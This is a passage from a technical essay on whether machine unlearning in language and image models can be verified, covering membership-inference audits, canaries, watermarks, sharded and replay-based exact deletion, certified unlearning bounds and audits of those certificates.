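Carlini and colleagues imagine two attacks. The first identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. The second is right about any given person 50.05 per cent of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but in a database of a million patients, the first exposes 1,000 people and the second is practically useless.

Deletion audits have the same weakness, and the usual choice of forget set makes it worse. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that nearly all evaluations pick the records to delete at random. A model memorizes some records far more than others, and a random sample contains many that it hardly memorized. Those records pass the test whatever the algorithm does, and they pull the average towards 0.5. Real deletion requests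 may not resemble a random sample. The woman's post is probably among the heavily memorized records, and she has more reason to ask for deletion than someone who posted a weather report.

Naderloui and colleagues developed RULI, an attack that runs a likelihood test on each record. It separately measures efficacy (how closely the unlearned model treats the record as a retrained model would) and privacy (how much an attacker can infer about the record). They found that testing random samples understates the privacy leak.

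For an individual, though, the verdict of a per-record test can be unreliable. In Hayes and colleagues' model with 140 million weights, LiRA's chance of recognising a training text was close to one half for many texts. That chance also varied between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.143, so changing the random order of the training data could flip the verdict on a text from "member" to "non-member". Long texts, and texts that came late in training, were generally easier to detect. A "non-member" verdict on the woman's post would mean little unless the tester also showed how often the attack recognises that post in models trained on it.

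### Why an outsider cannot prove that a model used her data

Before the woman can check a deletion, she may have to show that the developer used her post. Many researchers have proposed membership inference for this purpose. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that the method can't produce convincing evidence against a large commercial model.

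She would have to persuade a judge that the test seldom accuses an innocent developer. Let D₀ be the developer's training data without her post x. The false-positive rate is

FPR = Pr[the test flags x | the developer trained the model on D₀].

This probability is taken over repeated training runs without the post. She has one finished model, doesn't know what else is in D₀, and couldn't afford to train even one replacement. She therefore can't sample models trained without the post, and any figure she gives the judge is based on something else.

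One substitute is to run the test on posts written after the developer collected its data. Those posts are certainly non-members, but they mention newer events and may differ in style, so the model could predict her older post more easily even if it never trained on it. Even if the styles matched perfectly, the false-positive rate measured on those posts might not apply to hers. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all models, purely by chance, predict easily without having trained on it, while every other unseen text is hard to predict. Testing the other texts would give an estimated false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for that text is 50 per cent.

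Other researchers narrow the time window. One team used OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and compared papers posted to arXiv in the month before its cutoff with those posted in the month after. Simple classifiers couldn't tell the two sets apart, so the comparison was fairer. But this method works only for texts published near the cutoff. The developer may also have copied arXiv a year earlier, in which case none of the supposed members was in the training data.

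A third proposal compares the published text with drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues object that publication also changes the rest of the training data. In their example, J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt of the books from its data but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages. The model will still assign the published text a higher probability than the same text about Leo Osborne, because the rest of the web is full of references to Harry Potter. Likewise, if patients on a forum discussed the woman's post, a model could learn her story without training on her blog.

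Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference in laboratories, where testers control the data and can train models with and without the record. Auditors rely on the same control when they use membership attacks to put a lower bound on epsilon, the privacy parameter in certified unlearning. The argument is therefore a much bigger problem for the woman than for the developer, which knows what data it collected and could in principle retrain.

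A model's owner may be able to deny training on a record even when the accusation is correct. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) showed in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* that the owner can forge a training log that omits the disputed record but leads to almost the same weights. They did this for at least 87.8 per cent of the training pictures in CIFAR-10. They couldn't do it for outliers, so it might be harder to deny training on the woman's unusual post than on most others.

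In a deletion audit, the error to worry about is a false negative, in which the test finds nothing even though the post still influences the model. A low false-positive rate doesn't protect against this error, because a test that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero.

### What canaries, watermarks and extraction can show

Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence that do keep false accusations rare. The first is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in a document before publication, for example in a part of a web page's code that browsers don't display. The owner later ranks the set X of all strings that might have been drawn by the model's loss on each, and finds the canary's rank. If the model didn't train on the canary, the chance that it lands among the lowest k is at most k/|X|. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article.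 If the model's loss on that number is among the lowest 1 per cent of the billion possibilities, the newspaper can accuse the developer with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The test requires no retraining and no knowledge of the other training data. The string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

A watermark spreads a similar signal through the wording. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text uses green words more often than chance would allow. Zhang and colleagues show a passage with 28 green words where chance predicts about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion. Detection can work when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carries the watermark, but a single blog post makes up far less than that of a web corpus.

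The third kind of evidence is extraction, in which a prompt makes the model reproduce a long passage of the work. If there are |P| prompts to try and |U| plausible continuations, all about equally likely, the chance that one of the prompts produces the passage by coincidence is roughly |P|/|U|. For a passage of fifty words, |U| is so large that this chance stays very small even after many failed attempts. GEMA used this kind of evidence against OpenAI and Suno.

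Extraction is the test least suited to showing absence. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 of which were, and estimated how hard each would be to extract. For the easiest of the 713, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of success. A developer could therefore truthfully report that thousands of attempts had failed on each of the 713 texts, even though all of them were in the training data. Failing to find a watermark is also poor evidence of absence, since the signal may have been too weak to detect.

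Canaries come closest to a test of deletion, because we can calculate how they should rank in a model that never trained on them. In such a model, a randomly drawn canary is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. An owner who planted 20 independent canaries could check all their ranks after the deletion. The chance that all 20 fall in the better half in a retrained model is about one in a million, so that result would show that the canaries still influence the model. If all 20 fell in the worse half, the deletion would be just as suspect, because the algorithm would have pushed them lower than retraining would. An even spread would be evidence of deletion if the same canaries had ranked near the top beforehand.

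A test that uses canaries would provide evidence only about the canaries. A developer that spotted the strings could unlearn them without unlearning the diagnosis. The owner also has to plant them before the crawler arrives, and it is too late for the woman to do that.

### Checking the test on a model that never saw the data

A developer that can do some retraining would do better to run its membership test on a model that certainly lacks the deleted records and check whether the result is correct. Gulati and Wunder (2026) did this in *Deletion You Can Check* with two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two text collections, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (passages from books).

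For each of the four pairings, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 records and then chose 200 of them as the forget set. To make the retrained reference, they fine-tuned the same base model again on only the other 800. This takes far less compute than retraining a language model from scratch, but it does not cover what the base model learned earlier. They repeated everything three times with different random seeds. The membership score was a text's loss divided by its loss under the base model, and the comparison group was 300 records left out of fine-tuning.

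Since the retrained reference never saw the forget set in fine-tuning, a sound test should give an AUC near 0.5. Gulati and Wunder decided to accept anything from 0.45 to 0.55. The averages were:

| Collection | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

On BookMIA, the test gave a failing result to models that had deleted the data perfectly. The comparison group seems to be the cause. BookMIA labels each passage by whether it was probably in a language model's original training data. Gulati and Wunder drew the forget and retain sets from the "probably yes" passages and the comparison group from the "probably no" passages, which come from different books. Fine-tuning on 800 "probably yes" passages presumably changed how the models predicted other passages of that kind, including the 200 left out of fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning,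 the AUC was about 0.46 on both collections, so a check on the base model would not have revealed the problem.

For BookMIA and Qwen, they then replaced the comparison group with unused passages from the same pool as the forget set, and the AUC of the same retrained models moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They tried this fix on only one pairing, after seeing the failure. Nearly all the BookMIA passages reached the maximum length of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while hardly any of the ArxivMIA abstracts did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the collection from that of length.

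The choice of acceptance band is a judgement too. With a band from 0.48 to 0.52, both ArxivMIA tests and the repaired BookMIA test would also have failed. Still, a single case is enough to show that a membership test can reject a perfect deletion. This case is another form of the mismatch between old and new texts that Zhang and colleagues warn about, and Gulati and Wunder could detect it only because they had a retrained model to try the test on.

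### Passing the test by wrecking the model

A membership test can fail a good deletion if the comparison group is badly chosen. It can also pass a bad deletion, because it measures only whether the model responds similarly to two groups of texts. If an algorithm damages the model so badly that it predicts every text poorly, deleted and unseen texts may become equally hard to predict, and the AUC moves towards 0.5.

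To catch this, Gulati and Wunder require an unlearned model to meet three conditions at once, in addition to completing the procedure without numerical failure. Its membership AUC must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, on a test that the retrained reference has already passed. The change must also be aimed at the right records. For a set of texts P, with F as the forget set, they compute

shift(P) = [loss of unlearned model on P − loss of fine-tuned model on P] / [loss of retrained model on F − loss of fine-tuned model on F].

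A shift of 0 means that the algorithm changed nothing, and a shift of 1 on the forget set means that it raised the loss exactly as much as retraining did. The test requires a shift of at least 0.5 on the forget set and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the retain set. The model must also remain useful, so its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) may rise by at most 10 per cent on the retained records and on other text.

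They also measured how much the loss on the forget set changes when nothing is deleted. Repeating the fine-tuning with new random choices changed it by almost 0. A routine update on 200 new records changed it by 0.132 on ArxivMIA and 0.063 on BookMIA, so a developer could mistake some routine updates for the start of deletion.

On ArxivMIA with Llama, the retrained reference met every condition in all three runs, but no approximate method met them all in any configuration tested. The approximate methods were gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, NPO combined with the same training, and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to match the original on the retain set and diverge from it on the forget set. Gentle gradient ascent changed the model's behavior on the forget set too little, and stronger gradient ascent damaged the model.

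Some badly damaged models would have passed the membership test alone. In one series of seven gradient-ascent settings, four had an average AUC inside the accepted band, even though their perplexity on the retained records had risen to between 13 times and 49 million times its earlier value. Under another aggressive setting, the model collapsed in two of three runs and failed the usefulness condition in all three, yet it scored 0.501 on the repaired BookMIA test, closer to 0.5 than the retrained reference's 0.523.

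Averages were misleading here too. With one setting, the mean shift and mean perplexity over three runs both met the requirements, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test. Gulati and Wunder judge each run separately because a developer releases one model.

Every method failed the audit, but the test was narrow. Both models are tiny by current standards, the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, and each unlearning run had at most 100 updates. These results don't establish that NPO can't work on a larger model. The thresholds are also engineering choices, and a method might have passed with slightly looser ones. However, the membership score was simple, and a stronger attack such as LiRA might find traces that it missed, which would make the audit harder to pass.

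Sun and colleagues think the problem also affects undamaged models. A membership attack learns to distinguish records the model was trained on (members) from other records (non-members). Training pulls the weights towards members, while non-members have no effect on them. An unlearning algorithm, however, pushes the weights away from the records in the forget set. Those records may therefore end up with internal activations unlike those of either group, in which case the attack has no basis for classifying them. In support, they derive an upper limit on the attack's error that grows with this mismatch. They call the bias unavoidable, but an upper limit shows only that the error may be large. The objection also doesn't apply to a model that was actually retrained without the forget set.

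In place of an attack, they propose to estimate a proportion ρ from the model's activations, using

forgotten records ≈ (1 − ρ) × members + ρ × non-members.

A ρ of 1 would mean complete forgetting. They report that this method beats every membership-based audit they compared it with, and it needs no shadow models. But the formula treats forgotten records as a blend of the two groups, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these records resemble neither.

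A developer can also train a model to do well on the audit itself. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want providers to give users evidence of deletion, and suggest a score that compares the original model with the unlearned one. For each text, the provider subtracts the unlearned model's log-probability from the original's and averages over the words. The score measures how well this gap separates deleted texts from retained ones. On the TOFU benchmark, none of eleven unlearning methods combined a good score with thorough forgetting, intact abilities and resistance to membership attacks.

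Their remedy trains the unlearned model further until the gap on the deleted texts exceeds a fixed margin. In the finished system, however, the original model still drafts every answer, and a filter discards drafts with too large a gap. This is suppression by the definitions used here, yet the woman would receive an excellent audit score from a provider still running the model that had learned from her post. A second weakness is that the score depends on how much the model changes. If her post had hardly affected the original model, retraining without it would leave almost no gap, and the provider could not use the score to show her that the post had been deleted.

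### When deletions are rare

A regulator might want to find the deleted records in a large set by comparing the models from before and after the deletion. Gulati and Wunder tested detectors of this kind on their retrained models. The best two had nearly perfect AUCs, between 0.9936 and 0.9999, but AUC doesn't account for how rare the deleted records are.

Let π be the share of deleted records, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. The precision, meaning the share of flags that are correct, is

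precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a detector catches 98 per cent of deleted records and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If half of all records are deleted, 99 per cent of its flags are correct. If there is instead one deleted record for every 100 others, π is 1/101. Among 10,100 records, the detector then flags 98 of the 100 deleted ones and 100 of the 10,000 others, so 98 of its 198 flags are correct, a precision of 49.5 per cent.

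Gulati and Wunder projected that, at the same ratio, their two best detectors would have a precision of between 36.5 and 79.3 per cent, assuming that the error rates they had measured did not change.

The same calculation applies to a regulator searching for failed deletions. If a developer has honoured 10,000 requests and failed on 100, a test with these error rates would produce about as many false accusations as true ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce the false accusations to 10, compared with 98 true ones, so about 91 per cent of accusations would be correct.

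## Exact and certified unlearning

A developer can use a procedure that provably removes the data instead of membership tests. Exact unlearning retrains all or part of a model so that the forget set has no influence on the result. Certified unlearning allows some difference from a retrained reference but comes with a proof of how large the difference can be. Both guarantees assume that the developer actually runs the procedure.

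### Sharded training

The best-known exact method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*. The developer splits the training records at random into S shards, cuts each shard into R slices, and trains a separate model on each shard. Each model trains on its shard's first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the developer saves its weights before adding each new slice. The S models vote on each prediction.

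When the woman asks for her post to be deleted, the developer finds the shard and slice that contain it, loads the weights saved just before training on that slice began, and continues training without the post. The other models never saw the post, so they stay unchanged. The resulting models have exactly the same distribution of weights as if the developer had run the sharded procedure without her post from the start. The retrained reference is therefore a group of S models, whereas most developers would have trained a single model.

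Suppose there are 1 million records and training takes 10 passes over them, so retraining from scratch requires 10 million readings. With 20 shards, retraining one shard requires 500,000. If each shard is also divided into 50 slices, the number depends on which slice contains the post. If it is in the last slice, the developer repeats only the last stage, which takes about 19,600 readings, or 1/510 of full retraining. If it is in the first slice, the developer has to repeat all 500,000. On average, slicing multiplies the readings needed to retrain a shard by 2/3 + 1/(3R), where R is the number of slices. That gives about 337,000 readings here, or one-thirtieth of full retraining. However many slices there are, the average reduction from slicing never exceeds a third, because nearly every deletion forces the developer to repeat the late stages, which cover the most data.

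The savings shrink when many requests arrive together. If K requests fall on random records across S shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K. With 20 shards, 8 requests affect about 34 per cent of them, and 60 requests, or three per shard, affect 95 per cent. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the advantage disappears at about three requests per shard.

In experiments with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions. The share of pictures with the right answer among the model's top five guesses also fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each model saw too few examples of each category. Starting every shard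 from a model pretrained on public data makes the accuracy loss much smaller, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the public data.

A developer can't add sharding after training, because every part of a model trained on all the data has been trained on the post. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls sharding and checkpointing impractical once a model has been trained and deployed. Even when a developer plans ahead, applying SISA to language models means training one model per shard, running all of them for every answer, and accepting worse answers as the number of shards grows, according to *DP2Unlearning* (2025). Using fewer shards reduces these problems but makes each deletion take more computation, as *SoK* (2026) explains.

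### Exact deletion in language models

Researchers have carried out exact deletion on language models of up to 13 billion weights, but only for data added in fine-tuning. In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) leave the pretrained model unchanged and store what it learns from private data in small sets of extra weights called adapters. The developer divides the data into slices and trains the adapters in the last layer on slice 1. The developer then freezes those adapters, trains the ones a layer down on slices 1 and 2, and continues this way through the model. If someone whose record is in slice 3 of 5 asks for deletion, the developer switches off the adapters trained when slice 3 was added and all later ones. The earlier adapters were not trained on the record and keep working.

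Deletion then takes almost no computation, but the model also loses what those adapters learned from everyone else's data. A request to delete data in slice 1 disables all of them. The developer therefore trains several copies with the slices in different orders, and after each deletion uses the copy that lost the least. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a developer with L slices needs no more than L orders. The developer does this extra training before release, so this method needs planning too.

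In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) keeps a single model and replays its training. The original run has to save checkpoints and log the records in each batch, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete records, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before any of them appeared and repeats the run with blanks in their place. X tested this on further training of Pythia, an open language model with 2,775,208,960 weights, by removing 1,013 of 20,256 pieces of text. Every weight matched, bit for bit, that of a separate run in which the deleted records had no effect on training.

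The replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run 3,183, so replaying saved almost no time. If m deleted records are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the developer must repeat, on average, about m/(m + 1) of the run, even with a checkpoint just before the first deleted record. That is half the run for the woman's post alone and 95 per cent for 20 posts.

An exact match also depends on which retraining run is used as the reference. With a smaller Pythia model, X trained on the same remaining records but repacked them into new batches to fill the gaps left by deletion, and got different weights. Both runs retrain without the forget set, but the bit-for-bit guarantee covers only the run that leaves the gaps unfilled.

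X also deleted 400 of TOFU's 4,000 questions from a Llama model with about 1 billion weights. TOFU's statistical test compared the result with the benchmark's official retrained model and gave a p-value of about 0.00000004, a clear failure, even though the 400 questions could not have influenced X's model. The official model came from a different training run, and X used such a low learning rate that the Llama model may not have learned much about the fictitious authors. The result is therefore little evidence for or against replay, but it shows that an exact deletion can fail a benchmark with a mismatched reference model.

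### The meaning of epsilon and delta

Let U be the unlearned model and V a reference model that never used the forget set. Both are random. An unlearning procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set O of possible models,

Pr[U is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[V is in O] + δ

Pr[V is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U is in O] + δ.

O can be any set of models, such as all those that a particular membership test would flag. The inequalities therefore limit every test of the model, including tests nobody has invented yet.

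Suppose δ is 0 and a test flags 1 per cent of reference models. If ε is 0.1, the same test can flag at most 1.105 per cent of unlearned models, and an auditor who starts out thinking U and V are equally likely can become at most 52.5 per cent sure of having U. If ε is 5, then e^ε is about 148, so the test could flag up to 99.3 per cent of unlearned models, and the auditor could become 99.3 per cent sure. A certificate with an ε of 5 can be valid and still give the woman very little protection. The second number, δ, is an allowance for rare events in which the limit fails, and developers set it very low, for instance at 0.00001. When both numbers are 0, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

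Bourtoule and colleagues rejected guarantees of this kind for their own purposes because any ε above 0 lets the deleted record keep some influence.

The choice of V also matters. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (He, Yang and Chang, 2025) uses an ordinary retrained model. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) uses a retrained model that has also been put through the unlearning procedure, with nothing to forget. Under this second definition, a procedure that scrambles every model would receive an excellent certificate, because U and V would be equally useless.

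### From convex losses to neural networks

Most certificates require a convex loss. The graph of such a loss is shaped like a bowl, and with the usual penalty on large weights it has a single lowest point, which is where training ends. Linear and logistic regression work this way. Deleting a few records moves the lowest point slightly, and a formula called the Newton update estimates its new position. He and colleagues give it as

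w′ = w + (m / (n − m)) × H⁻¹ × g,

where w is the old model, n is the number of records, m is the number deleted, g is the slope of the loss on the deleted records, and H is the curvature of the loss on the others.

Suppose a model is a single number, fitted to the data 2, 4 and 9 by minimizing half the squared error. The best fit is their mean, 5. For deleting the 9, m/(n − m) = 1/2, H = 1 and g = 5 − 9 = −4, so w′ = 5 − 2 = 3. This is the mean of 2 and 4, so the update is exact. In logistic regression, the update lands slightly off the new minimum, but because the loss is convex, the developer can calculate how large the error can be and add enough random noise to hide it.

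A neural network's loss has many local minima, and retraining without the woman's post could end in a different one from the original training, so this argument gives no bound on the distance between the two models.

Noisy fine-tuning, which Anastasia Koloskova and colleagues published in 2025, limits the distance between models. The developer first shrinks the model's weights, if necessary, until their overall length is at most C₀. Any two such models are then at most 2C₀ apart, whatever data they trained on. The developer then fine-tunes on the retain set, clipping each gradient (the direction and size of the proposed change) to a maximum length C₁, pulling all the weights slightly towards zero, and adding noise to every weight from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Clipping limits how far one step can push two models apart, the pull towards zero brings them closer together, and the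 noise masks the remaining distance.

The blurring is easy to calculate for a single step. To hide a distance a, the developer pays

ε = q × a² / (2σ²) + ln(1/δ) / (q − 1),

where q is any number above 1, chosen to make ε as small as possible. With a = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a σ of 1 gives an ε of about 5.3, and a σ of 10 gives about 0.48.

Noise with a σ of 10 ruins a large model because it is added to every weight. In a model with d weights, the length of the noise vector is about σ√d. For one of the networks Dolgova and Stich use, which has 4.36 million weights, that is about 20,900, while the distance the noise has to hide is 1. They show the effect on ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, using the ten-category CIFAR-10 pictures. Its accuracy fell from 88 per cent to below 20 per cent as soon as noisy fine-tuning began, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning afterwards did not restore it.

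One remedy is to divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time while the others stay frozen. Each weight still gets the noise that the proof requires, but no single step disturbs the whole model. After the last block, the developer fine-tunes the whole model without noise. In a test that deleted one whole category from CIFAR-10, this method took 0.85 minutes and produced a model that was 83.4 per cent accurate on test pictures, while retraining took 46 minutes and reached 86.1 per cent.

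That certificate depends on an estimate, because Dolgova and Stich drop the initial shrinking and replace 2C₀ with an estimated distance between the original and retrained models. They estimate it by training ten pairs of models, with and without a deletion of the same kind, and choosing a cautiously high value. If the true distance is larger, the stated ε is too low, although the developer can recalculate it later without repeating the unlearning. On their own, ten pairs can show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 26 per cent of runs would exceed the largest distance observed, whereas the certificate's δ is one in 100,000.

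This weakness is accepted because a procedure whose certificate holds for any starting model can't promise both good accuracy and a large saving over retraining. Suppose noisy fine-tuning with such a certificate turns the original model into a good one in T steps. The certificate also holds for a model with random weights, so T steps from random weights must produce a model about as good, which amounts to retraining from scratch in T steps. Dolgova and Stich note that the argument applies to any method that fixes its number of steps without regard to the starting model.

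Rewind-to-delete, a method by Siqiao Mu and Diego Klabjan, avoids the arbitrary starting point. The developer returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains it on the retain set, and adds noise once at the end. The method's proof covers only training in which every update uses the whole dataset, which is not how language models are trained.

### The certificate and the code that runs

These proofs treat weights as exact numbers, but computers round them. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the file that a developer releases still satisfies the certificate. A service that handles one deletion after another usually updates stored totals instead of recomputing them from the remaining records, so rounding errors accumulate. After many deletions, the totals no longer quite match the data, and the released model may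 solve the stored equations exactly but still be too far from the retrained reference.

They work mainly with ridge regression, a convex method in which the retrained model θ solves the equation Hθ = B, where H and B are totals over the remaining records. Their check limits the error of a released model t without computing θ. It uses an approximate inverse P of H and the inequality

error ≤ |P(B − Ht)| / (1 − |1 − PH|).

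If H and B are the single numbers 2 and 6, then θ is 3. For a released model t = 2.9 and P = 0.49, the numerator is 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.098 and the denominator is 0.98, so the limit is 0.1, which equals the true error. The full version adds an allowance for rounding and for drift between the stored totals and the real ones.

In a stress test, nearly all the models that were too far from the reference passed a check against the stored equations. None of them passed Zhao and colleagues' check, although some good models did not pass it either. They then applied their approach to four published unlearning methods. For one, the point at which the developer had to retrain moved by up to four requests. For another, all 15 certificates they checked held up. A third method missed the accuracy target they had set, with a median error of 8.9 per cent relative to the retrained model.

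The number format alone can determine whether a model can meet the target for certified unlearning. In one test, BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, could not represent any model close enough to the reference to meet the target, while another 16-bit format could. A developer who proves a certificate and then converts the model to BF16 to save memory may have to prove it again.

In their language-model experiment, the certified part is still small. They froze the 3 billion weights of Llama-3.2-3B and certified deletions from a safety classifier on top of it, which has 3,073 weights. They certified the classifier at all 21 checkpoints, in about one second each. The guarantee covers the data that trained the classifier, but not anything Llama itself learned.

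### Turning guesses into a lower bound on epsilon

A proof can also fail because the model doesn't meet the proof's assumptions. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) presents a test that can detect this. In each run, the auditor trains a model on the retain set and a random half of a pool of data batches, then runs the unlearning algorithm on that half. The auditor then looks only at the unlearned model and guesses which batches in the pool it was trained on, using a version of the LiRA attack calibrated on earlier runs. If the unlearning is perfect, about half of the guesses will be right.

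An auditor's guesses can give a lower bound on ε. Suppose the pool has two batches, A and B, and the procedure is certified with some ε and a δ of 0. A model that learned and unlearned A is within ε of the reference, and so is a model that learned and unlearned B. The two models are therefore within 2ε of each other, and the auditor's chance of guessing correctly is at most e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε)). An auditor who is right 99 per cent of the time has shown that ε is at least ½ ln 99, or about 2.3. A larger pool can be halved in many more ways, so a long series of correct guesses is much harder to attribute to luck, and the bound can be far higher. The auditor may also skip uncertain batches. The published bounds hold with 95 per cent confidence.

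For methods without a valid certificate, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and a small network that predicts the next letter in Shakespeare's plays. With forget sets chosen at random from CIFAR-100, they found these lower bounds on ε:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 0.17 |
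| Newton-style update with noise | 142.5 | 4.18 |

An ε of 80 provides no meaningful guarantee. Fine-tuning on the retain set leaves the forgotten pictures easier to predict than pictures the model never saw, and gradient ascent may leave them harder to predict. The auditor can use either difference to tell the forgotten pictures from the unseen ones. The Newton-style method has a published certificate, but the proof assumes a convex loss, so a developer who cited it for a neural network would be making an unsupported claim. When the method was used on a neural network, it got the worst score of all.

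Noisy fine-tuning and rewind-to-delete passed the audit, with bounds far below their claimed ε. Noise is probably the reason, since it limits what anyone can learn about a particular batch from the finished model. But noisy fine-tuning scored close to 0 even when the developer's target ε was 100,000, which guarantees practically nothing. Either the method hides the data far better than its proof guarantees, or the audit is too weak to detect what remains.

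The two groups' scores are also less directly comparable than they appear. On CIFAR-100, Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited the uncertified methods with 4,500 batches of one picture each, and the certified methods with 6 batches of 750, because a single picture has too little effect to detect under heavy noise. There are only 20 ways to pick 3 batches out of 6, so by their formula, an auditor who guessed perfectly in all 100 runs on noisy fine-tuning would have obtained a bound of only about 3.2, and could not have reached a score of 50. The score near 0 still means that the auditor did little better than chance.

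A low score is generally weak evidence of unlearning. Gradient ascent scored 0.17 on Shakespeare without any certificate. In a simple linear regression with noise set for an ε of 10, the best bound obtained was about 2.5. The conversion from guesses to ε also works only when δ is 0, so it doesn't apply to certificates that rely on Gaussian noise, which have a δ above 0. Each audit takes at least 60 rounds of training and unlearning, which would be too much computation for a large language model. The test is useful for refuting a claim about an algorithm at a small scale, before a developer relies on the algorithm at a large scale.

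### Methods that use only the forget set

Every exact or certified method described so far needs the retain set, special preparation before training, or both. In their basic form, gradient ascent and NPO need only the forget set, so they take little compute. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) call such methods "local" and argue that they can't reliably match a retrained model if the original training happened in stages. Language models nearly always learn in stages, first from web text, then from examples of following instructions, then from safety training and so on.

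Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. Two models train on the same two datasets, one on A and then B, the other on B and then A. They end with slightly different weights because the later stage only partly overwrites the earlier one. Both then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set. If Δ is the difference between their weights at the start, then after t steps it is

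(I + M)^t × Δ, with M = (2η/k) × XᵀX,

where η is the step size, X holds the k forgotten examples and I is the identity matrix, which leaves Δ as it is. In one dimension, with a single forgotten example equal to 1 and a step size of 0.1, every step multiplies the difference by 1.2. A gap of 0.01 grows to 0.38 after 20 steps and to 14.7 after 40. Yu and colleagues prove that the gap between the models' predictions on new data also grows exponentially. Past a certain number of steps, at most one of them can be close to any given retrained model, and an algorithm that doesn't know the training history can't tell which one it has.

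One objection is that each model should have its own reference, retrained in the same order as the original. This objection weakens the theorem for short runs but not for long ones. The distance between the two references stays fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing, so at least one model must end up far from its own reference. A bigger limitation is that the proof covers only gradient ascent, which is known to diverge if run long enough. For NPO, and for language models in general, the evidence is experimental.

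Yu and colleagues took five Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights and fine-tuned each on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, mathematics, and polite refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, placing the refusals first, second, third or last, and then used gradient ascent, NPO or a variant called SimNPO to unlearn the refusals. The versions diverged within a few steps. In some cases, unlearning's effect on mathematics test scores differed by more than 20 percentage points between versions trained on the same data.

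In all but one combination of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last in training. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama and gradient ascent, the log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. In a smaller experiment, a model was taught two wordings of the same unsafe answer and then made to unlearn one. The other wording survived in four of the six training orders and disappeared in two. A developer who tried the algorithm on one model could therefore misjudge how thoroughly it would work on another.

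The experiments included no retrained reference model, so they can't show how far any of the models was from one. The argument is that several clearly different results can't all match one target. Small differences might fall within the normal variation between training runs, but a gap of 20 points is hard to explain that way.

The result doesn't apply to methods that use the retain set, change the training in advance, or have certificates based on further access to the data or the model. It therefore doesn't cover SISA, replay, noisy fine-tuning, or the many practical versions of gradient ascent and NPO that mix in ordinary training on retained data. The versions that failed Gulati and Wunder's audit also used such training. Yu and colleagues conclude that a developer can have at most two of three things: independence from the training history, retraining equivalence, and use of only the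 forget set. A developer normally knows how it trained its model, so it could give up the first, but nobody has yet shown a local method that makes good use of the history.

### Certifying without a retrained reference

A developer that can't afford retraining might hope to certify unlearning from the unlearned model alone. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) tried this with language models of at most 1.7 billion weights, small enough that they could also train reference models to check the verdicts. They taught each model two sets of invented facts and produced 820 candidates that were supposed to have forgotten one set, along with matched references that had learned only the other. The experiment covered 45 combinations of model and random seed.

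Their first certificate had three requirements. The candidate must not predict paraphrases of the forgotten facts better than it predicts facts it never learned. Damage to the retained facts must stay within a fixed limit. If the developer retrains the candidate on the forgotten facts, its predictions on other text must return close to the original model's.

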